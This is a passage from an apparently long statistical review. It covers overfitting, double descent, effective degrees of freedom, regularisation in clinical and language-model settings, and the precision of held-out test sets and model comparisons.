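The minimum-norm solution shrinks real effects as well as noise. When all inputs have the same variance, it keeps on average only a fraction n/p of the squared length of the true coefficients. In the example with a signal of 5σ², the error drops from 12.6σ² at 110 coefficients to about 4.5σ² near 200, then climbs towards 6σ², the error of a model that ignores the inputs. Even at its lowest, the error is far above the 1.33σ² of the model with 20 coefficients, so a second descent doesn't mean the largest model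 is best.

Interpolation does better when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. If the signal lies in a few high-variance directions, the minimum-norm solution recovers it almost fully. The noise can spread across a great many low-variance directions, where it hardly affects predictions for new cases. The error of an interpolating model can then approach σ² as the sample grows, which is called benign overfitting. Patil and colleagues describe a classification in which overfitting is benign if the excess error vanishes, tempered if it settles at a positive value and catastrophic if it grows without limit. For minimum-norm least squares, the variances of the inputs in different directions determine which of these happens.

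None of this can occur when error is measured on fresh outcomes at the old inputs, because every interpolating model then has the same expected error of 2σ². Much of classical statistics concerned that setting, and *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) suggests that this partly explains why so few statisticians noticed a second descent.

### Degrees of freedom for new cases

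Since the classical degrees of freedom are always n for an interpolating model, they can't separate a good one from a bad one. Patil and colleagues therefore define a version for new cases by matching. Their reference is least squares on a correct linear model with d Gaussian inputs, whose optimism on new cases is

σ²[d/n + d/(n − d − 1)].

Any other model's new-case degrees of freedom is the value of d at which the reference has the same optimism as that model. This value doesn't have to be a whole number. The reference's optimism rises from zero at d = 0 to infinity at d = n − 1, so every model with non-negative optimism has exactly one match.

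They do this in two ways. One uses the actual outcomes, so a model's misfit can add to its degrees of freedom. The other, which they call intrinsic, refits the model to pure noise and measures only its tendency to follow noise. For minimum-norm least squares with independent Gaussian inputs and n = 100, the intrinsic version works out as follows:

| Coefficients | Optimism on pure noise (units of σ²) | Classical degrees of freedom | New-case degrees of freedom |
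|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.52 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 10.90 | 90 | 90 |
| 110 | 12.11 | 100 | 91 |
| 150 | 3.04 | 100 | 69 |
| 300 | 1.50 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1.11 | 100 | 41 |

The model with 300 coefficients overstates its accuracy about as much as an ordinary regression with 50. The error on new cases still can't fall below about 38. A model that interpolates its training data, when fitted to noise, has an apparent error of zero but an error on new cases of at least the noise variance σ², so its optimism is at least σ².

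Patil and colleagues' own example also has 100 samples and up to 300 features, but the true relationship is nonlinear, so extra features help the linear model approximate it. The classical degrees of freedom rise to 100 and stay there, while the intrinsic new-case version falls once there are more than 100 features. The model that predicts best has more features than samples, yet its new-case degrees of freedom are fairly low. They prove that the intrinsic version falls in this way for large samples. For the version that includes misfit, they prove only that it rises until the number of features equals the number of samples and is highest there.

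The measure is circular as a way of predicting accuracy, because computing it from data requires an estimate of the error on new cases, for which the paper suggests cross-validation, and an estimate of the noise variance. It converts a known amount of optimism into a more familiar unit.

### Does the curve fold back into a U?

Curth and colleagues argue that double descent doesn't contradict the U-shaped curve, at least outside deep learning, because the famous plots combine two ways of adding parameters. They repeated Belkin and colleagues' experiments with 10,000 images of handwritten digits. In one experiment, a single decision tree gets more leaves until it can't grow any further. After that, the extra parameters come from averaging more trees.

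When Curth and colleagues increased the number of leaves and kept the number of trees fixed, the error followed a U-shaped curve or levelled off. When they increased only the number of trees, the error only fell. The second descent began exactly where the experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and they could move or remove the peak by switching earlier. Boosting, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, gave the same result.

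Least squares has a similar but less obvious switch. The minimum-norm solution is provably the same as ordinary least squares on n derived inputs, essentially the principal components, which are the directions in which the original inputs vary most. Up to p = n, each new feature adds a coefficient to the fit. After that, the number of fitted coefficients stays at n, and new features only improve the components. In the digit experiment, the new features made the weakest components much stronger, so noise in the outcomes had less effect on the fit.

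Curth and colleagues then replace the parameter count with an effective parameter count. Many models predict with a weighted sum of the training outcomes, Σ sᵢ(x₀)yᵢ. The effective count is n times the average of Σ sᵢ(x₀)² over new inputs, which equals n/k for a model that averages the k nearest neighbours. When they plot test error against this count, the curves for trees, boosting and regression all become U-shaped again.

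Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, extend the effective number of parameters to neural networks by treating each training step as approximately linear. They trained networks of increasing width to tell cats from dogs. Once the networks were wide enough to fit the training data perfectly, further increases in width came with a lower effective number of parameters for test images, though it kept rising for training images.

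Allerbo and Schön (2026) raise probably the best objection in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*. They say that these new-case measures, including the one by Patil and colleagues, are implicitly defined through the error on new cases, so a plot of error against them can never show double descent. The pure-noise example supports them. The variance of a prediction there is σ²Σ sᵢ², so the error is exactly σ²(1 + effective parameters/n). Plotting error against effective parameters therefore gives a straight line whatever the data, so the plot can't be used to test whether the classical curve was right.

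With a real signal there is also bias, so the plot is a little more informative. The measure by Curth and colleagues also has a practical use, since it doesn't require the outcomes of the test cases. Among boosted models with almost no training error, those with fewer effective parameters tended to have lower test error, so the measure could help to choose between models whose apparent errors are nearly the same.

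Allerbo and Schön's alternative uses the model's feature vectors for its inputs instead of prediction error. They average the squared cosine of the angle between the vectors over random pairs of inputs, then subtract that average from 1. The score is close to 0 when the model gives all inputs nearly the same features, and close to 1 when the feature vectors are nearly at right angles to each other.

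On this scale, double descent remains for random forests and for regression on random features. It disappears for neural networks and boosting, where the complexity eventually falls as the models get larger. The double descent seen for neural networks on the digit images may come partly from how the networks were initialized. Belkin and colleagues started each smaller network from the trained weights of the one before, but started the larger networks from random weights, and the second descent began at the size where they switched. On a set of photographs, Allerbo and Schön started every network from random weights and still found double descent as the number of hidden units increased, though not as their own measure of complexity increased.

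Both groups reproduce the second descent when they plot error against the original parameter count. They disagree about how to define complexity for random forests, but the definition doesn't affect which forest predicts better.

### Does deep learning need its own theory?

Wilson thinks more flexible models don't always overstate their accuracy more. Even simple models can fit noise perfectly and still predict well, and Wilson argues that older theory accounts for this. The unifying idea is a soft inductive bias, which means allowing a very flexible set of rules but preferring the simpler ones among those that fit the data. Wilson's main example is a polynomial with a larger penalty on higher powers of x. Across three problems and a range of sample sizes, a 15th-degree polynomial with this penalty did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial. A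 150th-degree version could fit pure noise perfectly and still gave sensible curves for structured data.

The formal part of the case changes one step in the bound for M rules. It gives each rule h its own weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allows that rule a share δP(h) of the total failure probability. The term ln M then becomes ln(1/P(h)). If simpler rules get more weight, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C for a model that compresses to C bits. The bound therefore depends on the compressed size of the fitted model, not on what else the architecture could have fitted. A network that has memorised random labels can't be compressed much, so this kind of bound passes Zhang and colleagues' test.

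However, the model must be compressed drastically, to about 1,400 bits (under 180 bytes), to keep the added term below 0.1 with 50,000 training cases. PAC-Bayes bounds reduce this term by covering a whole distribution of similar models rather than a single one. Wilson cites a result by Lotfi and colleagues for a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With at least 95% probability, the network's error rate is at most 16.6%.

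Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, doubt that such numbers explain much. They found that many measures of generalisation were unstable under minor changes to training settings that barely affected a network's test error. In one experiment on images of clothing, lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm, a measure based on the size of the weights, from around 0.1 to 100,000 or more. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to such changes, but it gave nearly the same values for three image sets of clearly different difficulty. They also criticise Lotfi and colleagues' bounds, arguing that a tight bound isn't necessarily an explanation.

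One of their results supports Wilson. A PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that random weights would fit the training data tracked the difficulty of the images and the amount of label noise. But the bound doesn't account for how the network was trained, and the method they use to compute it can't capture the features a network learns.

Wilson's more intuitive explanation of double descent is also incomplete. It relies on effective dimensionality, which roughly counts the directions in parameter space that the data determine. Curth and colleagues show that for least squares without a penalty, this count stays at n however far the number of parameters exceeds n, so it can't explain the second descent in that case. Wilson reports evidence that larger neural networks end up easier to compress, and suggests that simple solutions take up a growing share of the parameter space, but describes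 the reason as an open question.

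## How far does regularisation reduce the overstatement?

Regularisation can make optimism as small as the analyst wants, because a strong enough penalty stops the model from responding to the data. But the penalty also introduces bias, so the analyst must choose one that removes more noise than signal. Trial and error works well when there is plenty of validation data, but the chosen strength can be badly wrong when there are only a few dozen patients.

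### Weakening the pull of each outcome

By Efron's theorem, optimism at the old inputs depends on how strongly each fitted value follows its own outcome. Ridge regression weakens this pull by adding a penalty to least squares. It minimises

Σ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)² + λ Σβⱼ²,

where β holds the coefficients and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The fitted values are Hy, with H = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ. We can rotate any table of inputs into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value d that measures how widely the sample spreads along it. Least squares reproduces everything the outcomes do along each direction, while ridge reproduces only the fraction d²/(d² + λ). The trace of H is the sum of these fractions:

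df = Σ d²/(d² + λ).

Suppose three inputs have d² values of 100, 10 and 1, and λ = 10. The fractions d²/(d² + λ) are 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09, which add up to 1.5. The three coefficients therefore count as 1.5, and the optimism is half that of least squares.

But ridge also introduces bias, because it shrinks the signal by the same fractions as the noise. The table gives the errors for this example with 20 cases, in units of σ². The squared length of the true signal along each direction is σ² in the weak case and 4σ² in the strong one.

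| Fit | Apparent error | Fresh outcomes, same inputs | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, either signal | 0.85 | 1.15 | 0.30 |
| Ridge, weak signal | 0.96 | 1.11 | 0.15 |
| Ridge, strong signal | 1.12 | 1.27 | 0.15 |

Ridge halves the optimism in both cases, since bias cancels out of it, but it improves the predictions only when the signal is weak.

A stronger lasso penalty generally keeps fewer variables, so it uses fewer degrees of freedom. In the earlier example with 100 noise variables, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 cuts the expected number of variables kept from 32 to about 5 and the optimism from 0.63 to 0.09. But a higher threshold also further shrinks the coefficients of variables with large true effects.

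Early stopping has a similar effect to ridge. Gradient descent starts with all coefficients at zero and repeatedly adjusts them slightly in the way that lowers the squared error fastest. After t steps of size η, the fit reproduces a fraction 1 − (1 − ηd²)ᵗ of the outcomes' component along each direction. With the same three values of d² and η = 0.005, the degrees of freedom are about 1.5 after 12 steps, 2.4 after 100 and 3.0 after 1,000.

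Averaging several models (ensembling) leaves the optimism at the training inputs unchanged if the models differ only in their random starting values, because the average responds to each training outcome exactly as strongly as its members do on average. The squared error of the average equals the members' mean squared error minus the variance of their predictions. At the training inputs, subtracting this variance lowers the apparent error and the error on fresh outcomes equally. The members often disagree more at new inputs, so averaging reduces the error more there. In the extreme case of interpolating models, the members all agree at the training inputs, so averaging can reduce the error only at new inputs.

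Averaging does reduce the influence of each outcome on its own fitted value if each member is fitted to only part of the data. In bagging, the analyst fits each member to its own bootstrap sample, which contains about 63.2% of the distinct cases. Suppose each member predicts the outcome of the nearest case in its sample. A case's own outcome determines its fitted value in 63.2% of the members. Averaging the members therefore reduces the degrees of freedom from n to 0.632n, and the optimism from 2σ² to 1.26σ².

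### What happens when one case changes

Efron's theorem covers squared error at fixed inputs. Another identity holds for any loss and for wholly new cases. Let zᵢ be the i-th case and f̂ the rule fitted to the sample. Now replace zᵢ with a fresh case from the population, refit, and call the result f̂⁽ⁱ⁾. Then

expected optimism = (1/n) Σ E[ℓ(zᵢ, f̂⁽ⁱ⁾) − ℓ(zᵢ, f̂)].

The second term gives the apparent error. In the first term, f̂⁽ⁱ⁾ is fitted to a sample of the same size from the same population, and zᵢ is a new case for it, so its expected loss on zᵢ is the out-of-sample error. Optimism is therefore the average rise in the loss on a case when another case replaces it in the sample. For the plain average, this is 2σ²/n.

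A penalty limits how far replacing one case can move the fit. Suppose the procedure minimises the average loss plus (λ/2)Σβⱼ², and the loss on each case is convex in the coefficients and changes by at most G per unit of distance they move. (This λ is 2/n times the ridge λ above, where the penalty was added to the sum of losses.) The objective is then strongly convex, so moving a distance Δ away from its minimum raises it by at least λΔ²/2.

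Let Δ be the distance between the coefficients before and after the replacement. Each set minimises its own objective, so adding the two inequalities gives a total rise of at least λΔ². The two objectives differ only in one case, with weight 1/n, so the total rise is also at most 2GΔ/n. Hence

Δ ≤ 2G/(λn), and expected optimism ≤ 2G²/(λn).

For logistic regression with input vectors no longer than 1, the log loss has G = 1. With λ = 0.01, the optimism is at most 0.02 for 10,000 cases and at most 0.2 for 1,000 cases. The second bound is large compared with 0.69, the log loss from giving everyone a probability of 0.5. A larger λ lowers the bound but also pushes every prediction towards 0.5. The bound doesn't cover the lasso, whose penalty isn't strongly convex, or deep networks, whose loss isn't convex in the weights.

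### Predictions that are too extreme

Shrinking the coefficients also corrects a common symptom of overfitting in clinical models, a calibration slope below 1 on new patients.

An unpenalised logistic regression always has a slope of 1 on the data it was fitted to. The slope is the b in a second logistic regression with log-odds a + bη̂, where η̂ is the first model's fitted log-odds. The second regression can only multiply the first model's coefficients by b and adjust its intercept. The first model's coefficients and intercept already maximise the likelihood, so the second regression can't improve on a = 0 and b = 1. *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (Takano, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is true even if the logistic model is wrong.

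On new data, the slope of outcomes on predictions is usually below 1, because noise in the estimated coefficients spreads out the predictions but not the outcomes. In a linear regression with p coefficients fitted to n cases, estimation error adds about pσ²/n to the variance of the predictions, where σ² is the noise variance. On average, it adds nothing to their covariance with new outcomes. If the true signal has variance V across cases, the slope is therefore about V/(V + pσ²/n), which is 0.83 when V = σ², p = 10 and n = 50.

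A shrinkage factor S corrects this by multiplying every coefficient except the intercept, which the analyst then re-estimates to keep the average prediction right. The ideal S is the slope that the uncorrected model would have on new data. Because a positive S doesn't change the ranking of the cases, the AUC stays the same. A common estimate, due to Van Houwelingen and Le Cessie, is

S = 1 − Q/LR,

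where Q is the number of candidate coefficients and LR is twice the gain in log-likelihood over a model with only an intercept. With Q = 10 and LR = 50, S is 0.8. In linear regression LR is about nV/σ² + p, which gives the same ratio as before.

Pate, Martin and Riley (2026), in *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression*, tested this formula in about 14,000 simulated settings with 250 data sets each. When the achievable AUC was between 0.80 and 0.85, the estimated factor was on average 0.10 too high, so the predictions remained too extreme. When the achievable AUC was between 0.60 and 0.65, the factor was 0.14 too low. The average bias, ignoring sign, was 0.077 for the formula and 0.024 for a bootstrap estimate, which is calculated by refitting the model to bootstrap samples and averaging the slopes of those models on the original data.

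Ridge and lasso shrink the coefficients during the fit, so the calibration slope on the sample used for fitting is generally above 1. *Shrinkage invalidates the Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2026) gives an extreme example, a penalised model for diagnosing glaucoma with a slope of 2.43, and attributes this entirely to the penalty. On new patients, a slope that high would mean the predictions were much too cautious.

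### Language models trained on repeated text

Developers train language models to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and measure the log loss per token. The usual regulariser is weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights slightly at every training step, much like a ridge penalty.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, limited the training data to 200 million tokens of web text and measured loss on held-out text from the same source. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, training a model with 300 million parameters for too many epochs, or passes over the data, raised its held-out loss. A model with 1.4 billion parameters also did worse than one with 600 million, even with the learning rate and number of epochs tuned for each size.

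They then tuned the weight decay too. The best value was 0.8 for the smallest model (150 million parameters) and 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting, for the two largest. Held-out loss now fell steadily as model size increased, approximately following 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. This agrees with regression theory, in which a well-tuned penalty removes the peak of double descent.

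An ensemble that averaged the outputs of three 300-million-parameter models had a loss below 3.43, the predicted limit for a single regularised model of any size. With an unlimited number of members, the predicted loss was 3.34, or 3.27 if each member trained for more epochs with less weight decay. Members that individually overfitted more therefore made a better ensemble. Kim and colleagues suggest this may be because the members learned different things from the same text.

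Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put a number on the overfitting. The simplest version of their formula for held-out loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U,

where N is the number of parameters, U the number of unique tokens and R the number of extra passes over them. E is the loss that no model can avoid. The second term is the cost of a model that is too small, and the third is the cost of too little data, with repeated tokens counted as if they were new. The last term adds the cost of overfitting, which grows with repetition and with the size of the model relative to the data.

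They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the first three terms to the single-epoch runs, then measured how far the loss in longer runs exceeded the prediction. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, so under this formula a model could repeat its data about three times as often for the same excess loss. In a version with more fitted constants, which matched the data better, the excess loss rose faster than the number of repeats, so the true increase is probably less than threefold.

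Strong weight decay raised the loss at every compute budget when models saw each token only once, and lowered it only when tokens were repeated enough. With 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations for training, the model that the paper's formula recommended for strong weight decay had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 20.3. The model it recommended for the standard amount had a perplexity of 23.1.

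Two smaller studies had similar results. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), stronger weight decay, with the learning rate and number of epochs retuned, lowered the held-out loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42 on 100 million tokens. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model for 100 epochs on 75 million tokens. Its held-out loss reached a minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16 and then rose, so early stopping would have avoided most of the run. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones moved the minimum to epoch 28 and lowered it to 3.841.

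These experiments measure held-out loss, whereas optimism is the gap between held-out and training loss. The coefficient P measures how much worse repeated text is than the same amount of fresh text. Strong weight decay cut P by 70% and probably reduced optimism too, but not necessarily by the same proportion.

### Unstable penalties in small clinical samples

Medical researchers often have data on only a few hundred patients, or fewer, to estimate both the model and the strength of the penalty, λ. They usually try many values of λ and keep the one with the best cross-validation score.

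In *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance*, Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary logistic regression with seven shrinkage methods. They simulated 60 settings with 1,000 data sets each and checked the models on a million new cases. Shrinkage brought the calibration slope closer to 1 on average, but usually made it vary more between samples.

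The table shows results for five uncorrelated predictors when half the patients have the outcome. Each figure is the root mean square of the slope's logarithm, which is ideally zero, so a slope that is always wrong by a factor of two would score 0.69. Firth's correction is a mild penalty that needs no tuning.

| Patients | No shrinkage | Ridge | Lasso | Bootstrap factor | Firth's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
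| 30 | 1.25 | 2.23 | 4.05 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 1.39 | 2.91 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 500 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

With 30 or 50 patients, ridge and lasso did worse on this measure than no shrinkage. This setting was unfavourable for them, and shrinkage generally improved the measure across all the settings. The lasso sometimes dropped every variable, which the study scored as a slope of 10.

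The amount of shrinkage was also usually negatively correlated with the amount needed. The formula 1 − Q/LR suggests why. If a sample happens to exaggerate the predictors' effects, LR is large, so the formula shrinks the coefficients very little, although they need more shrinkage than usual. Efron's correction for the error rate had much the same problem. Firth's correction was the exception, with a consistently positive correlation, but it shrank the coefficients only slightly.

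Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, found similar instability with 20 predictors, 15 of them noise. With the smallest samples, some methods produced slopes from about 0 to 5 on new data. With large samples, the range was roughly 0.8 to 1.2. For a blood pressure model with seven predictors, they estimated a shrinkage factor of 0.94 (95% interval 0.77 to 1.18) with 262 patients. With 50 patients, the estimate was 0.78 and the interval was 0.43 to 1.21, a range that includes both drastic shrinkage and none.

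Better tuning can solve only part of this problem. In *To tune or not to tune*, Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues (2021) used simulated patients' true risks to find the best ridge penalty for each sample. Even this penalty varied substantially between samples, so a penalty that is ideal for one sample can be wrong for the next. However, some tuning methods reduce the variation. In simulations with 900 patients, *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning* reports smaller and less variable penalties from its modified methods than from standard cross-validation.

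Some earlier results were more encouraging. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* used simulations based on 128 patients with penile cancer, 25 of whom had the outcome. All the shrinkage methods improved calibration compared with maximum likelihood, though ridge tended to shrink too much. These results are compatible with the later findings, since a method can improve calibration on average and still fail in many individual samples.

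Riley and colleagues recommend collecting enough data that the expected shrinkage factor is at least 0.9, so that a mistake in estimating it matters less. Whether a study meets this target depends on how its sample size is calculated. Pate and colleagues found that when the achievable AUC was between 0.80 and 0.85, sample sizes based on 1 − Q/LR gave an average slope of about 0.84. Planning by simulation raised the average to 0.90, but the slope still varied considerably between individual models.

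### Does a regularised model still need validation?

A regularised model still needs validation. Some optimism usually remains unless the penalty is so strong that the model ignores the data. The formulas for the size of this optimism assume that the analyst fixed the penalty in advance, and they leave out the error caused by bias.

In practice, analysts use validation to choose how strongly to regularise. The language-model researchers compared losses on held-out text and found that the usual weight decay was too low, and clinical researchers usually tune their penalties by cross-validation. Because the analyst picks the setting with the best validation score, that score is slightly too good, and an unbiased estimate requires data not used for tuning.

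Validation can contradict the expected need for shrinkage, as it did for an ovarian cancer model described by Van Calster and colleagues. Researchers had considered 52 coefficients in data from 754 patients, 191 of them with cancer, and had selected 12 predictors without any shrinkage. The model's calibration slope on 312 other patients was 1.09, although one would expect a slope well below 1 after so much searching. The usual formula would have multiplied the coefficients by 0.89 and moved the slope further from 1, to 1.22. However, only 75 of the 312 patients had cancer, so the slope of 1.09 was quite uncertain.

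## What does a held-out test set show, and what does it cost?

A held-out test set shows how well one particular model predicts new cases. The analyst sets some data aside before fitting and uses it only to score the finished model, so the score avoids the optimism of apparent performance. This leaves fewer cases for fitting the model, and the score is imprecise if the test set is small.

Statisticians call this the hold-out method, and they usually split the data at random. According to *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), they typically use two thirds of the data for fitting and one third for testing, though analysts with a large data set may hold out only a tenth.

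### Why the score is unbiased

Unlike the training cases, the test cases had no part in choosing the rule. Once the fitting is over, f̂ is a fixed function, and its loss on a test case is a random draw from the losses it would have on new cases. With m test cases, the average loss therefore has the right expected value:

E[(1/m) Σ ℓ(yⱼ, f̂(xⱼ)) | f̂] = out-of-sample error of f̂.

The held-out test score is unbiased regardless of how the analyst arrived at f̂ or how many coefficients it has. Even a network that has memorised random labels gets an unbiased score, which will be close to chance. The score estimates the performance of this particular fitted model, so it doesn't measure how well the same procedure would do if fitted to another training sample.

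The result and its usual margin of error depend on three conditions:

- The test cases come from the population in which people will use the model. A random split ensures only that they come from the same source as the training data, which may be a single hospital.
- The cases are independent. If test cases resemble each other, the score is still unbiased but less precise than the usual formula suggests. If they are related to training cases, the score is usually too good.
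- The analyst uses the test set once. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that if someone tests many models and keeps the one with the lowest test error, that error will be too low, sometimes substantially.

### The margin of error

If a model has an accuracy of a on m independent cases, the standard error of that accuracy is √(a(1 − a)/m). The usual 95% interval is a ± 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that the measured accuracy is approximately normally distributed.

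Hoeffding's inequality gives a more cautious margin without that approximation. The probability that the test accuracy differs from the true accuracy by more than t is at most 2exp(−2mt²). Setting this to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40/2m). For an accuracy of 0.80, the figures are:

| Test cases | Standard error | Usual 95% margin | Hoeffding's 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.078 | 0.136 |
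| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.043 |
| 2,500 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.027 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.014 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Hoeffding's margin is wider because it holds for any true accuracy and any number of cases. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) uses Hoeffding's inequality to plan test sets. An estimate within 0.1 of the true value with 95% confidence takes 185 cases, and one within 0.01 with 99% confidence takes 26,492.

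The bound for M candidate rules also used Hoeffding's inequality, but it needed an extra ln M term because the training data had selected the rule. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) avoids this term by treating the trained network as one fixed classifier, so the margin of error is the same for a huge network as for a logistic regression with two coefficients. However, the inequality requires a loss with a limited range, so it doesn't cover log loss.

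The usual confidence interval can be too narrow when the test set is small. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. In simulations with 100 cases per test, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for 20 correct answers out of 20 runs from 0.84 to 1.

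Related cases can cause a much larger error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of DROP, a reading test for language models with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once. The standard error is 0.44 points if we treat the questions as independent, but 1.34 points in Miller's clustered version, which adds the covariance between questions on the same passage. The test is about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. Underestimates may be common in this field. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

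### Rare outcomes

A large test set can still contain little information about a rare outcome. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test patients have a disease. Accuracy can mislead here, as in the earlier cancer example, so a doctor would care more about sensitivity, the share of sick patients that the model identifies. Only the 100 sick patients count towards sensitivity, so an estimate of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.04. Testing another 10,000 healthy patients wouldn't reduce that error.

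The AUC has a similar limitation, because every pair it compares includes a case with the outcome. So does a check of whether the predicted risks are right overall. If a model correctly puts the expected number of events at 100, chance alone will typically move the observed number up or down by about ten. Cowley, Farewell and colleagues recommend at least 100 events, and preferably 200, for testing a model on new patients (*Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, 2019).

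Few clinical data sets are large enough to hold out that many. If 50 of 1,000 patients have the outcome, a random fifth of the patients will include about ten who have it, and a sensitivity estimated at 0.80 will have a standard error of 0.13.

### Comparing two models

To find out which of two models is better, it helps to test both on the same cases. Otherwise one model might win because its cases were easier. Suppose models A and B both classify the same 1,000 cases:

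| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 780 | 20 |
| A wrong | 50 | 150 |

Model A's accuracy is 0.80 and model B's is 0.83. If the two scores came from separate test sets of 1,000 cases each, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.80 × 0.20/1,000 + 0.83 × 0.17/1,000) = 0.017. The 95% interval for B's lead would run from about −0.004 to 0.064, so the models could be equally good.

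A paired analysis takes the difference case by case. It is +1 on the 50 cases that only B got right, −1 on the 20 that only A got right, and 0 on the other 930. The mean is still 0.03, but the variance is 0.07 − 0.03² = 0.069, so the standard error is √(0.069/1,000) = 0.008. The interval now runs from 0.014 to 0.046, which is good evidence that B is better. In general,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B),

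so pairing helps when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same cases. It requires the result for each case, which published tables of average scores don't provide.

Language models add another source of noise, because they can answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. HumanEval, a programming test, has only 164 questions. A difference between two models that each solve about half of them must be around 11 percentage points to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison, and 8 points in a paired one. If each model also answers every question many times and the analyst averages the results, 2 to 4 points can be enough. Averaging removes only the noise in the answers, so the noise from having few questions remains even with unlimited repetition.

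The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of models, and six models already form 15. Testing each pair at the 5% level makes the chance of finding at least one false difference much higher than 5%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead fits one statistical model to all the scores, with the ordinary paired test as a special case.

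### The cost of fitting to less data

Holding out cases makes the model worse, especially when it has many coefficients relative to the amount of data. In the earlier least-squares example with 100 cases, holding out 20 raises the expected error on new cases from 1.05σ² to 1.07σ² with five coefficients, but from 2.02σ² to 2.72σ² with 50.

A held-out test set also gives a less precise estimate of accuracy, because it contains only some of the cases. Bates and colleagues compared an 80/20 split with cross-validation, which eventually uses every case for testing. In their simulations, the confidence intervals from the split were usually a little over twice as wide. This is expected with a fifth as many test cases, because the width of an interval is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of cases (√5 ≈ 2.2).

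A different random split also gives a different accuracy estimate, because both the model and the test cases change. With 60 test cases, an accuracy of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.05, so one split might give 0.75 and the next 0.85 even if the two models are equally good. In their CRASH-2 simulation, Collins and colleagues also split each sample 70/30. A sample of 200 patients left 60 for testing, about nine of whom would have died. The test AUC varied widely between samples, and its average was below the 0.815 of the model fitted to all the patients. Holding out only 10% made it vary even more.

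Collins and colleagues generally advise against random splits. They argue that splitting a small data set leaves too few cases, while in a very large one the apparent performance is already accurate. They also worry that researchers will keep splitting until they get a score they like. The argument about large data sets holds for their logistic regression with 14 predictors, but not for an interpolating model, which has zero apparent error at any sample size. They accept a split when refitting a model many times would take too much computation, if both parts are very large.

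### Refitting on all the data

After the test, the analyst has to decide which model to use. The tested model has a valid score, but it was fitted to only part of the data. Refitting the same procedure to all the data usually gives a better model, but no untouched cases remain to test it on. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues observe that practitioners rarely want to leave useful data out of their final model, so many refit and report the tested model's score.

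That score then belongs to a different model. Bates and colleagues show that without refitting, the split gives an unbiased estimate and a valid standard error. After refitting, the interval is no longer valid. For least squares with a correct linear model, they prove that the standard error is too small on average, for two reasons:

- It leaves out the luck of the training part. Models fitted to different samples of 80 cases differ in accuracy, but the standard error covers only the random choice of test cases.
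- It leaves out the effect of sample size. The score describes a model fitted to 80 cases, while the final model is fitted to 100.

The second reason matters most when there are many coefficients. In the 50-coefficient example, refitting lowers the expected error by 0.70σ², so the test estimate is too high for the refitted model by that amount on average. That is most of the standard error from 20 test cases, which would be about 0.86σ². With five coefficients, refitting lowers the expected error by only about 0.01σ².

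In one simulation, Bates and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with 20 inputs to 100 cases. The split gave an average estimated error rate of 33.3%, while the refitted models had a true error rate of 28.7%. This bias is at least cautious, since it makes the models look less accurate than they are. Bates and colleagues consider the fault in the standard error too small to be "a major worry in practice".

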